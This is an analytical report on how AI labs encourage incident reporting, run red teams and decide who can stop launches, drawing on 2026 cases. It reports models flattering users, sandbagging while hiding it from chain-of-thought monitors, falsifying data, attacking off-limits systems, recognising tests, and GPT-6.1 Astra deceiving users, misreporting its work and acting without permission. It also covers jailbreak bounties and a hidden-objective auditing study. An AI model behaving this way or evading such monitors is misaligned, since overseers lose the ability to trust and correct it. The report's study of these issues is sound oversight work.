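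An AI lab would find parts of NASA's reporting system for pilots hard to copy. Leaving out a pilot's name hides them among many thousands of others, but an unnamed report about one training run may still point to a team of six. Most labs also both receive the report and set the reporter's pay. And because NASA keeps no record of who sent a report, it cannot easily write back later to say what came of it.

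### Bonuses for accident-free periods

Some employers reward workers for having few accidents. An employer might, for example, pay each worker $100 if nobody reports an injury all year. Workers can earn the money by being careful or by not reporting injuries. In the model, the lost bonus makes r negative. If an engineer loses a bonus worth 4 by reporting, the engineer will stay silent even at a lab that acts on half of all reports, because reporting is worth 6 and silence is worth 7.

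Group bonuses add pressure from colleagues. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review, describes a trial of such a bonus among drivers. Each group started the year with 200 Swedish kronor per vehicle, lost 100 or 200 for every accident that one of its drivers caused, and spent what remained on a party or a trip. A near miss or an odd result in a safety test is easier to leave out of a report than a crashed car.

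In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 180. The refinery had tied bonuses to low rates of injury and illness, and an independent panel later found that workers feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions. The case appears in *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a study by the US Government Accountability Office.

Little research has tested whether bonuses based on injury rates discourage reporting, although people often cite the Texas City disaster as an argument against them. GAO found six studies, published between 2001 and 2011, on the effects of safety incentive programmes. Only two looked at whether workers reported fewer injuries, and neither found a link. Experts and industry officials told GAO that these bonuses may discourage reporting, and two studies are too few to prove them wrong. Texas City doesn't settle the question either,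 because workers who could lose a bonus there also had reason to fear reprisals.

The evidence against punishment is somewhat stronger. A study of apprentice carpenters by H. J. Lipscomb and colleagues found that reporting of injuries was 50% less prevalent where employers disciplined workers over them. According to Verisk, which supplies data to insurers, the same researchers saw "minimal evidence" of a link between reporting and incentive programmes. The US Government Accountability Office estimated that in 2010 almost 70% of US manufacturers disciplined workers for unsafe behaviour, while 22% rewarded low injury rates.

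An AI lab that paid a team for launching on schedule, or for a quarter without a severe incident, would give its testers a reason to keep quiet about problems. It is safer to reward workers for pointing out hazards or suggesting improvements. GAO estimated that 14% of manufacturers had programmes that rewarded this kind of behaviour. Such rewards may not work for long. In *A qualitative study of the reasons for low patient safety incident reporting*, nurses in Indonesia said hospitals should pay more for incident reporting, but the paper also cites a randomised experiment in which higher pay had only a short-term effect.

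### Blameless reviews in software engineering

Software companies usually hold a review, called a postmortem, after a serious outage. In a blameless postmortem, the company promises not to punish people for honest mistakes they describe. The online marketplace Etsy helped popularise the practice in 2012, and Google's site reliability engineers use it widely.

The people involved write down what they saw, what they believed at each moment, what they did and what effect it had. Reviewers start by assuming that each person acted sensibly on the information available, and ask why the action made sense at the time. They then agree on fixes, give each one an owner, and circulate the review so other teams can learn from it. The promise lowers p for the people who know most about the mistake, and the list of fixes raises a.

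Google's handbook on running large services describes an engineer whose software release took down a critical service for four minutes. The engineer kept the outage short by reversing the change at once. Colleagues gave the engineer two bonuses for handling it well, and thousands of staff, including the company's founders, applauded at a company meeting. Because the reward was for the response, it gave nobody a reason to cause an outage.

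In a blameless review of the alert at OpenAI on 27 June, reviewers would ask the on-call staff what they could see when they advised that the evaluation could continue, how many other alerts they were handling, and what downsides they expected from a pause. Staff who expected their answers to count against them would have good reason to say little.

Most of the evidence that such reviews increase reporting comes from companies that use and recommend them, which makes it weak. Reviews also begin after something has gone wrong, so they encourage early reports only if staff conclude from them that it is safe to admit smaller problems, or if the company reviews near misses the same way.

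### What labs pay outsiders

A bug bounty is a payment to an outsider who finds a flaw and reports it privately. When OpenAI opened a bounty program for its software in 2023, it excluded flaws in how its models behave. The company said these were not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. Labs now also pay for reports of some of these flaws.

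The table shows the highest rewards in the main programmes. The figure for OpenAI's security programme comes from *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026), and the figure for its safety programme comes from SecurityWeek. Google's comes from *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay that criticises all three companies' programmes as too narrow.

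| Programme | What it pays for | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Weaknesses in its software | $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 |
| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks | $35,000 |
| Google, AI products | Rogue actions by AI systems, leaks of private data, theft of a model | $20,000 |
| OpenAI, safety | Harmful actions by agents, leaks of company information, ways around account bans | $7,500 |

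A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model past its safeguards, and a universal one works across a wide range of harmful questions. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer rewards for universal jailbreaks, which they test with a set of questions about biological dangers. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward from $25,000 to $50,000 and made the programme permanent. The reward in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* depends on how detailed and accurate the harmful answers are. Both companies choose participants from applicants and require them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's participants need the company's consent to publish a jailbreak, even one it has fixed.

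In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public programme for other safety problems, but it excludes jailbreaks. It covers attacks in which hostile text hijacks somebody's agent, for example to leak that person's data, if the attack works at least half the time. The essay's objection is that a rare failure can still do great harm, since an attacker may need to succeed only once. OpenAI has a reason for a threshold, because models respond unpredictably and its engineers cannot easily fix what they cannot reproduce. But the rule also excludes faint early signs of problems, which might be useful to a safety programme.

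When the essay appeared, OpenAI's safety programme had rewarded only six findings, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. According to the essay, the most likely explanation was that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust. Too few people may also have known about the programme, or OpenAI may have been reluctant to pay. The company does not publish which reports it rejects or why, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

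OpenAI's top reward for security flaws is about 23 times the top reward in its safety programme. In November, the company more than quadrupled the typical reward for medium, high and critical security findings. It also added a multiplier for high-quality reports, such as those that reliably demonstrate the flaw. In the model, this reward attracts fewer worthless reports than a flat payment would, because it rises with the value of the report. It also favours people who wait until their evidence is complete.

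Labs have other ways to hear from outsiders. Anthropic has opened a channel for reporting jailbreaks that make its Claude Fable 5 model help with hacking. In October, the security company Gray Swan relaunched a public contest with $300,000 in prizes for breaking leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

### When rewards attract worthless reports

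Bounties for ordinary software show that paying for reports can attract invalid ones. The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, found that 65.3% of the reports they received did not describe a bug. *curl bug-bounty stats* attributes this partly to "luck-seekers" hoping for easy money. The problem grew when people began to generate reports with AI, and the project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

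Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its own open-source software on 1 October. It blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). GitHub, which hosts software projects, had split its bug bounty program into public and private schemes in July after a similar surge in submissions (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

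These bounties paid only for valid findings, so a flat reward was not the cause. AI had reduced t, the effort of writing a report, to almost zero. A 1% chance of winning $1,000 is worth $10 on average, which is more than the cost of a few minutes with an AI tool. Expert reviewers still had to spend time checking the reports.

AI also produces good reports. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, knew of more than a hundred AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes, according to etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties*. Private programmes that select their participants, such as the biology bounties, avoid most of the bad reports, but they also exclude capable people without a track record.

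### What labs offer their own staff

A bounty for outsiders would not have helped OpenAI find the warnings that preceded the Hugging Face break-in. The agents' message board was on an internal service, where the company's own staff and tools were best placed to find it.

Labs have published reviews of a few incidents. In spring 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. Its review disclosed that some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because its other tests and the reactions of trial users were good, and it later called this the wrong decision. That admission gave testers some reason to think that a vague early concern would count for more next time. In August OpenAI was still reviewing how staff had responded to the signs before the Hugging Face break-in. That review will be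 a harder test because it concerns decisions by particular people.

It is unclear whether any frontier lab credits early reporting in pay or promotion, because companies seldom publish their criteria for either. Most internal incident reviews are also hard for outsiders to see unless the incident becomes public. Labs have announced in detail how they pay outsiders who report problems, although their own staff can usually see a problem sooner.

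### False alarms, gaming and negligence

Any lab that makes reporting easier will get more mistaken reports. If one report in 50 is right and each takes two hours to check, finding a real problem takes 100 hours. That is a small burden compared with a break-in at another company, but an on-call team that is already behind may not have the hours, and after 49 false alarms it may dismiss the real report too. NASA deals with this by inviting reports of incidents however insignificant they seem, employing specialists to read them, and setting a high bar for issuing alerts. A lab that asks for more reports without assigning people to check them is likely to be overwhelmed, as curl was. Unlike a public bounty, though, a lab draws its reports from a limited number of staff with reputations to protect, so a flood of invented reports is unlikely unless it pays for each one.

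Paying for each report also encourages people to game the system. They can split one fault into five reports or hold a finding back until the reward goes up, and an employee who writes the code could plant the fault. OpenAI reduced the incentive to delay when it raised its security bounties, by applying the new rates to reports it had not yet paid for and topping up payments from the previous 30 days. For staff, it is safer to recognise people afterwards for how they handled a problem, as Google did with the engineer who reversed the faulty release. Acting on more reports is harder still to exploit, because the reporter gets only a fix.

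The aviation system's waiver does not cover deliberate violations or incompetence, which addresses another objection, that reviews without blame protect careless people. A lab could set similar limits, in keeping with a just culture. Someone would still have to decide which acts were deliberate, and staff will trust the promise of reviews without blame only if those decisions seem fair.

The objection is stronger when senior people are involved. A review that covers only faults in the system can describe an executive's choice as "schedule pressure", as if nobody had chosen the schedule. If the two OpenAI employees' account is right, executives deliberately put speed ahead of better monitoring and had the authority to decide otherwise. A blameless review can record who made such a decision and what they knew at the time, and leave the board to judge whether it was acceptable.

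## What internal red teams do and what makes their findings count

Even a lab that rewards early reports hears only about problems that someone happened to notice. An internal red team searches for problems nobody has noticed, before an outsider finds them or the model causes harm unprompted.

### Three kinds of testing

In misuse and security testing, staff play a hostile user who wants forbidden help, or a criminal trying to hijack someone else's agent. They test the model together with its safeguards because a real attacker would face both. In dangerous-capability testing, staff look for the most harmful thing the model could do, so they usually switch safeguards off and give it good tools and plenty of time. In an audit of a model's tendencies, which Anthropic calls an alignment assessment, staff give the model ordinary-looking work and check whether it deceives people, cheats or oversteps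 its permissions without being told to.

Labs publish many of the results in a system card, a document that describes a new model's tests and safeguards. The examples in the table come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Kind of testing | What staff want to know | A result for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and security | Can somebody get past the safeguards? | Staff found new jailbreaks and added protections against them |
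| Dangerous capability | What could the model do at its best? | It broke into a test version of a well-protected browser in 29 hours, and into the official version 12 hours later |
| The model's own tendencies | What does it do when nobody asks it to misbehave? | A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of 54,218 simulated coding tasks, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol |

A model that refuses a dangerous question has passed a misuse test, but in a capability test the refusal may hide what the model knows. Astra correctly answered 63% of 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, well below the 80% that OpenAI took as the experts' level. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. A team that used the lower score would have concluded that the model knew less than the experts.

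### One exercise from scope to retest

OpenAI's search for jailbreaks in Astra, before the release in September 2026, shows how an exercise runs.

OpenAI's red team looked for universal jailbreaks in biology and hacking. OpenAI assumes that some will always exist, so it aimed to make finding them take a lot of time and resources. It divided the work into retrying old jailbreaks, systematically varying known ones and automatically searching for new ones. Scoping a dangerous-capability test begins with threat modelling, which means working out who might cause severe harm and where a model would help them most. Google DeepMind's threat modelling for Gemini 3 Pro drew on published research, case studies and expert surveys. The company acknowledged that its estimates of harm were "highly uncertain" because there is little history to go on.

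OpenAI's red-teamers could read Astra's chain of thought and the internal policies behind its safeguards, which customers cannot see. This let them work out why an attempt had failed and adapt the next one. OpenAI measured the effort in computing time, and one part of the automated search took an estimated 200,000 hours, or about 23 years, on a single standard AI chip, not counting the models that played the attacker.

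In the tests, the old jailbreaks and their variations produced no working attacks on a benchmark of software flaws. The search for new jailbreaks, however, found some that got Astra to help develop such attacks.

A finding then needs a severity rating. OpenAI describes its rating method when discussing the outside firms that tested Astra in the same period. Assessors first determine how much forbidden help a jailbreak unlocks, then how much it damages the model's performance. A jailbreak that makes the model answer anything, but badly, is less dangerous than one that leaves its skills intact. Testers are asked to submit a complete record of each attack so engineers can reproduce it.

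OpenAI added protections against the new jailbreaks and kept testing those protections with new and adapted attacks. Variations matter because a fix may block one version of an attack without removing the underlying weakness. Jailbreaks from earlier rounds also go into the tests for later models, so a good finding remains useful after the launch.

A technically good red-team exercise can still change nothing. For its findings to count, a red team needs enough access to find the problem, enough time to find it before the decision, a manager who is not responsible for the launch date, and colleagues who must respond to what it reports.

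### Access to the model and its training

The clearest evidence on access comes from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), in which Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to have a hidden goal. They gave it invented documents about 52 biases in the scoring systems that labs use to train chatbots, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited other biases that appeared only in the documents.

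Four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal. Three had the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its training data, and all three found the goal. Between them they searched the data, examined the model's internal workings and studied its behaviour. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, as a customer would, and did not find the goal.

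One unsuccessful team is a small sample, and it differed from the others in its members as well as its access. The experiment probably also overstates the value of training data, because the invented documents described the very biases that the model was exploiting. Training data may contain no such description of a tendency that a model picks up by accident. Still, a lab that lets its red team use only the finished product is choosing the one arrangement that failed in the experiment.

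Access matters even more when models can recognise tests, because good behaviour during a test then proves less. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined Astra before its release. In 41% of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting, Astra's chain of thought mentioned that it was being tested, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5. Apollo could not compare Astra with its immediate predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it had no access to that model's chain of thought.

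### Time before the decision

Apollo tested Astra for three days and could read its chain of thought on two of them. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, because the testing was short and the model was aware of being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also ran short of time and did not complete its tests of how well monitors could catch Astra misbehaving as an agent.

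The number of days a red team has for testing matters because some misbehaviour is rare. If a model misbehaves in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, so p was 0.0017. A tester with time for only 100 runs would have had about a 16% chance of seeing this at least once. A 95% chance would have taken about 1,760 runs, a number that a model with millions of users will reach almost at once.

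A red team can also run short of time in less visible ways. It may get the final version of the model only after the company has announced the launch, or it may test an early version that engineers then retrain. OpenAI executives treated the release date as fixed when they told two worried employees that tests had to keep to the schedule.

The deadline can also come well before launch, when employees start using the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that since the Hugging Face break-in, the company has required a model like Astra to pass alignment tests before staff can use it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also covers a review process before internal deployment.

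### A separate reporting line

A launch manager who also manages the testers can weaken their findings without hiding any, by narrowing the scope of the tests, giving access late, questioning a severity grade or leaving a result out of the summary that executives read. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department showed the same weakness in a different industry when it changed its model's assumptions after an unwelcome stress test result.

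For Astra, OpenAI staff wrote an internal report on the safeguards, and the company's Safety Advisory Group used it to make a recommendation. The company's leaders then decided that the safeguards were sufficient. This process lets findings reach the leaders without depending on the product team, provided the report reflects what the testers found. That is hard to check from a system card, which records results but seldom identifies who sets a tester's pay or who can change a severity grade.

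The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is Google DeepMind's main policy on severe risks, and its April update added a section on governance. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in a newsletter on frontier AI risk, describes the update as an improvement overall but the new section as thin, and criticises the framework for still relying on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

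Separating the red team from the engineers who built a model has drawbacks. The engineers know where the model is likely to be weak, and a separate team may hear late about a change in training or get less help when it asks. A workable compromise is for red-teamers to work alongside the engineers while someone outside the launch team sets the red-teamers' pay and makes the final decision on how severe their findings are. The evidence for separation is weaker than the evidence on access, since it comes mostly from accidents in other industries.

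### A duty to answer: the GPT-4o update

Under a duty to answer, someone with authority must respond to a finding before launch by fixing the problem, delaying the launch, or accepting the risk and recording why. When OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, in April 2025, it had no such rule for vague concerns about a model's personality.

OpenAI soon withdrew this update because it made ChatGPT flatter its users. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

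OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reviews the checks that came before the release. Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while.

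OpenAI's expert testers spend time talking with each new model, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". Those who sensed that something was off with this one did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. They were experienced model designers, so this was not a red team in the strict sense. OpenAI chose to rely on its measurements over the testers' unease.

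The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's A/B tests used the same kind of rating. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to score well on approval ratings. OpenAI now believes that this reward and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy.

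The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed how it approves launches:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can now block a launch.
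- The company committed to blocking on indirect or qualitative evidence, even when A/B tests look good.
- Each launch needs explicit approval of the model's behaviour.
- Tests for sycophancy became part of the process, and hands-on testing was to carry more weight in the final decision.

OpenAI also planned a trial phase in which volunteers would give feedback before some launches. Under the new rules, leaders can still decide that an expert's unease is not serious enough to block a launch, but they have to do so openly as part of the approval.

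The original decision to launch had some justification. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, points out that odd models are common during development, that it is hard to pin down what is wrong with one, and that relying on qualitative judgements "feels risky". If expert testers feel uneasy about half of all updates, and most of those turn out fine, their unease alone is a poor reason to stop one. OpenAI's review does not give the share of updates that make testers uneasy. But OpenAI could have responded to a vague warning without cancelling the launch, for example by giving testers two more days to work out what felt wrong.

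Findings from outsiders can also go unanswered. The Straits Times reports that independent researchers found several security flaws at OpenAI, and that the company at first dismissed them. OpenAI says it acts promptly on reported problems.

### What test findings changed in 2026

The finding with the largest visible effect concerned Astra's ability to hack. OpenAI concluded from its tests that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework. At that level, a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened and tested the safeguards. OpenAI encrypted saved versions of the model and paused any work that did not meet its new security and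 monitoring rules. At launch, it limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

The red team deserves only part of the credit. Testing established what Astra could do, but the Hugging Face break-in only weeks earlier had made it much harder to argue for going ahead as planned. OpenAI responded to the break-in by pausing some of its frontier training for two weeks, and it restarted one large training run only on 28 August. Later in September, OpenAI scrapped another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, as Smith (2026) reported in *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch*.

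A smaller finding changed how Anthropic deployed Claude Fable 5 in June. Before the release, Anthropic found that some of the model's responses to users who talked about suicide and self-harm were worse than its predecessor's. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the standing instructions in its own app, and left fixing it in training for later models. The change let the launch go ahead, but it does not protect people who use other companies' products built on the model, because those companies write their own instructions.

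Google DeepMind has been less specific. In the model card for Gemini 3.6 Flash, a model released in July, the company wrote that it had "recently strengthened the mitigations" for severe risks and was still working on resistance to jailbreaks. It did not say which test result prompted the change.

Some serious findings did not stop a release. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought reveals less about misbehaviour than its predecessor's did. When testers told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate wrong answers. The same monitor had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably.

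OpenAI responded to this finding by publishing the results and explaining that it was still confident in the release because Astra had respected safety restrictions better than GPT-5.6 Sol in other tests. It also promised not to accept a further decline beyond a certain limit unless it had new ways to show that its models are aligned. But OpenAI did not publish the limit, so outsiders cannot tell when a future model crosses it. The reassurance also relies on tests of behaviour, which are less convincing for a model that often recognises tests and can hide a deliberate failure when told to. In OpenAI's favour, its evidence that Astra can hide such failures comes mostly from tests in which the model was told to.

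### Internal and external testers

OpenAI's own staff found new jailbreaks in Astra, while four outside firms found none that met the company's criteria for severity. The firms could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked an attempt, but the staff could also see the model's reasoning and the internal policies. The comparison is rough, because the two groups may have put in different amounts of effort and OpenAI did not report their findings against a single standard. The result is still what one would expect if access matters as much as the 2025 experiment suggests. Internal testers can also start months earlier, when a problem is still easy to fix in training.

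Outside testers are useful because they think of different questions. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test in which a model could cheat on very hard hacking tasks by attacking nearby systems that were off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55% of runs and Astra never did. AISI ran a related test, a simulated security challenge in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 samples. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500. Astra often suspected that the situation was simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much that suspicion affected its behaviour. Still, OpenAI's test alone would have given a more favourable picture of Astra.

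External testers are not fully independent either. The lab decides what they can see and for how long, and private firms depend on it for further work. OpenAI describes its long relationships with such firms as an advantage, because testers who know its safeguards can refine their methods from one launch to the next. But these relationships also give the firms a reason not to upset a client. Some outside work mainly confirms what a lab already believes. Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5.1 poses a low risk of speeding up AI research dangerously, and METR's tests were consistent with that. Such agreement is stronger evidence when the outside testers could have published a different conclusion.

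Outside scrutiny can also improve a lab's own work indirectly. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had affected outside parties during hacking tests. Anthropic had found them by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, staff gathering transcripts to share with METR found a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts.

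## Who can stop a training run or a launch

A red team can find a serious fault two days before a launch, and the launch can still go ahead because testers seldom have the right to stop it. When the evidence is unclear, people without that right have to persuade those who hold it.

### Four kinds of decision right

Suppose a safety team concludes on Tuesday that a model should not go out on Thursday. What happens next depends on the team's rights:

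- With a right to advise, the team gives its opinion, and the launch manager can carry on without replying.
- With a right to an answer, the launch waits until someone with authority has responded to the objection.
- With a veto that leaders can override, the launch stops when the team objects, and goes ahead only if the chief executive or another senior leader orders it.
- With a final veto, no manager can go ahead until the team withdraws its objection.

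A veto that a chief executive can informally override in a meeting is little more than advice. A veto that no one can override protects best against a leader who is determined to launch, but it also lets one team hold up a product over weak evidence.

A team's right to stop work may also cover only one stage of a model's development or use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, groups the company's safeguards under research, internal deployment and external deployment. A team that can veto a public release may have no authority over a training run, or over staff use of the model in the weeks before release.

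Stopping a model can be very fast once somebody decides to intervene. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts the output of models in the company's research clusters within 35 seconds of that decision.

### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets out who decides about severe risks. Staff test a model and send a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of employees. The group judges whether the model has crossed the High or Critical danger threshold. If it has, staff write a second report on the planned safeguards. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a High or Critical model, and also requires them while a Critical model is being developed.

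At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision, but the committee does not have to approve a launch in advance. If the board reverses a launch decision after release, the company can withdraw the model from customers but cannot undo what they have already done with it.

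OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has a right to advise, but OpenAI says it cannot "filibuster", meaning that leaders can decide without its participation. Leaders appoint the group's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, which a spokesperson described as a balance between continuity and "fresh and timely perspectives", according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. A member who wants to stay longer therefore needs the approval of the leaders whose plans the group reviews.

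Two other rules make the group's advice harder to ignore. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive information, so they can notice when leaders go against that recommendation. OpenAI also promises in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 to document why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company wrote the framework to meet Californian and European law.

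In the same document, OpenAI says it does not deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. For details of who decides, the document refers readers back to the *Preparedness Framework*, under which the chief executive decides what risk to accept.

Accounts differ on who now does the work behind the reports. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that both sides accept that senior staff in existing teams are responsible for particular risks, but worries that no single team now looks at all the risks together. Jain presumably does, but a head of safety has less time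 than a dedicated team to look for risks that fall between two specialists' areas.

The rules are also changing. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It had not finished the update by 7 August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported eleven days later that the rewrite was in progress.

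### Who decides at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's main policy on severe risks is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the October 2024 version, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer jointly decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. Before releasing a model, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. The board could therefore object before the release, but the policy did not require its consent.

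Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework made internal councils at Google DeepMind and Google responsible for approving a response to dangerous capabilities. A council's decision depends less on one person's judgement than a chief executive's does, but it can be harder to tell who was responsible for it.

Both companies have revised these documents since, so the details may have changed.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that labs' policies share, including internal and external oversight and a commitment to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards are ready. That commitment is hard to enforce if the people who made it also judge whether the condition has been met. Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 rules, senior executives made that judgement.

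### Why a launch team should not decide alone

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a sensible launch team can make a bad decision for everyone else. Suppose 2% of new models have a serious fault, and a launch gate catches 60% of the faulty models but wrongly stops 10% of the sound ones. Each stop causes a loss of 10 units, mostly from delay, and gives engineers time to fix any fault. Releasing a faulty model causes a loss of 500 units.

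The harm that the gate prevents, averaged over all launches, is

0.02 × 0.60 × 500 = 6

The gate stops 1.2% of all models correctly (0.02 × 0.60) and 9.8% by mistake (0.98 × 0.10), or 11% in total. The average cost of these stops is

0.11 × 10 = 1.1

The gate is clearly worth having, since it saves 6 and costs 1.1 per launch. But the answer changes if the person deciding feels all of the delay and only part of the harm:

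| Who decides | Share of the harm they bear | Harm prevented, as they feel it | Cost of stops | Is the gate worth it to them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who counts everyone's losses | 100% | 6 | 1.1 | Yes |
| A company whose customers and the public bear most of the harm | 10% | 0.6 | 1.1 | No |
| A launch team | 1% | 0.06 | 1.1 | No |

The launch team sees the gate's cost as about 18 times its benefit, and would reach the same conclusion after an actual warning. Only about 11% of the models the gate stops are faulty, so launching a stopped model causes an expected harm of about 55, while delaying it costs 10. The team bears 1% of that harm, or 0.55, so it would rather launch. Its experience would seem to confirm this, because roughly nine out of ten stops would turn out to have been unnecessary.

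Passing the decision up to the chief executive helps only if the chief executive bears more of the harm. In this example, the gate seems worthwhile only to a decision-maker who bears more than about 18% of the harm. The company in the table bears less than that, so even its board might reasonably conclude that the gate was bad for the company. Legal liability or regulation could raise the company's share of the harm.

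Giving the decision to a safety team that takes the blame for every released fault but none for delays also has problems, because the team would want to stop every model. With these numbers, stopping every model would prevent harm of 10 per launch and cause losses of 10, which is no better than having no gate. This is an argument for giving the decision to someone who answers for both kinds of mistake, and for having a safety team whose objections that person cannot quietly drop.

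Among other things, the example leaves out that staff on launch teams often care about harm to strangers, and that a public failure can end careers. Nobody knows the true rate of serious faults, but if the other numbers stay the same, the gate is worthwhile as long as more than about one model in 300 has a serious fault.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI's most extensive known pause followed the Hugging Face break-in. The company immediately paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided case by case which work could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a further two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold.

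OpenAI attributed the pause to the break-in and the early evidence about Astra's hacking ability. It used the time to isolate risky work from the internet and to extend its monitoring, which it estimated would add about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

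The pause followed partly from OpenAI's written rules, which require safeguards during development once a model is Critical. The evidence on Astra was uncertain at that point. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says only that tests and expert assessments left OpenAI unable to rule out that level. Treating a model as Critical when that level can't be ruled out is the cautious approach, and OpenAI had written this practice into its governance document in May.

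OpenAI's top leadership made the decision. Sam Altman wrote on X that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outstripped safety work, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI has not published what the Safety Advisory Group recommended. It released Astra just under four weeks after it first announced its doubts.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

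In late September OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. The company had designed the model to handle more complex tasks without human help.

Saachi Jain told The Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed to meet OpenAI's internal standard in alignment tests. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave a false account of what it had and had not done. It also continued tasks without the user's permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when this was risky. *消息称 OpenAI 取消发布 AI 模型 GPT‑6.1 Astra* (杨, 2026) has the most detailed summary of the Journal's interview. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a separate New York Times report that the model did not meet safety standards.

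These faults are especially serious in a model that works alone. A user who hands over an afternoon's work doesn't watch each step, so they have to rely on the model's own account and are less able to catch a false report.
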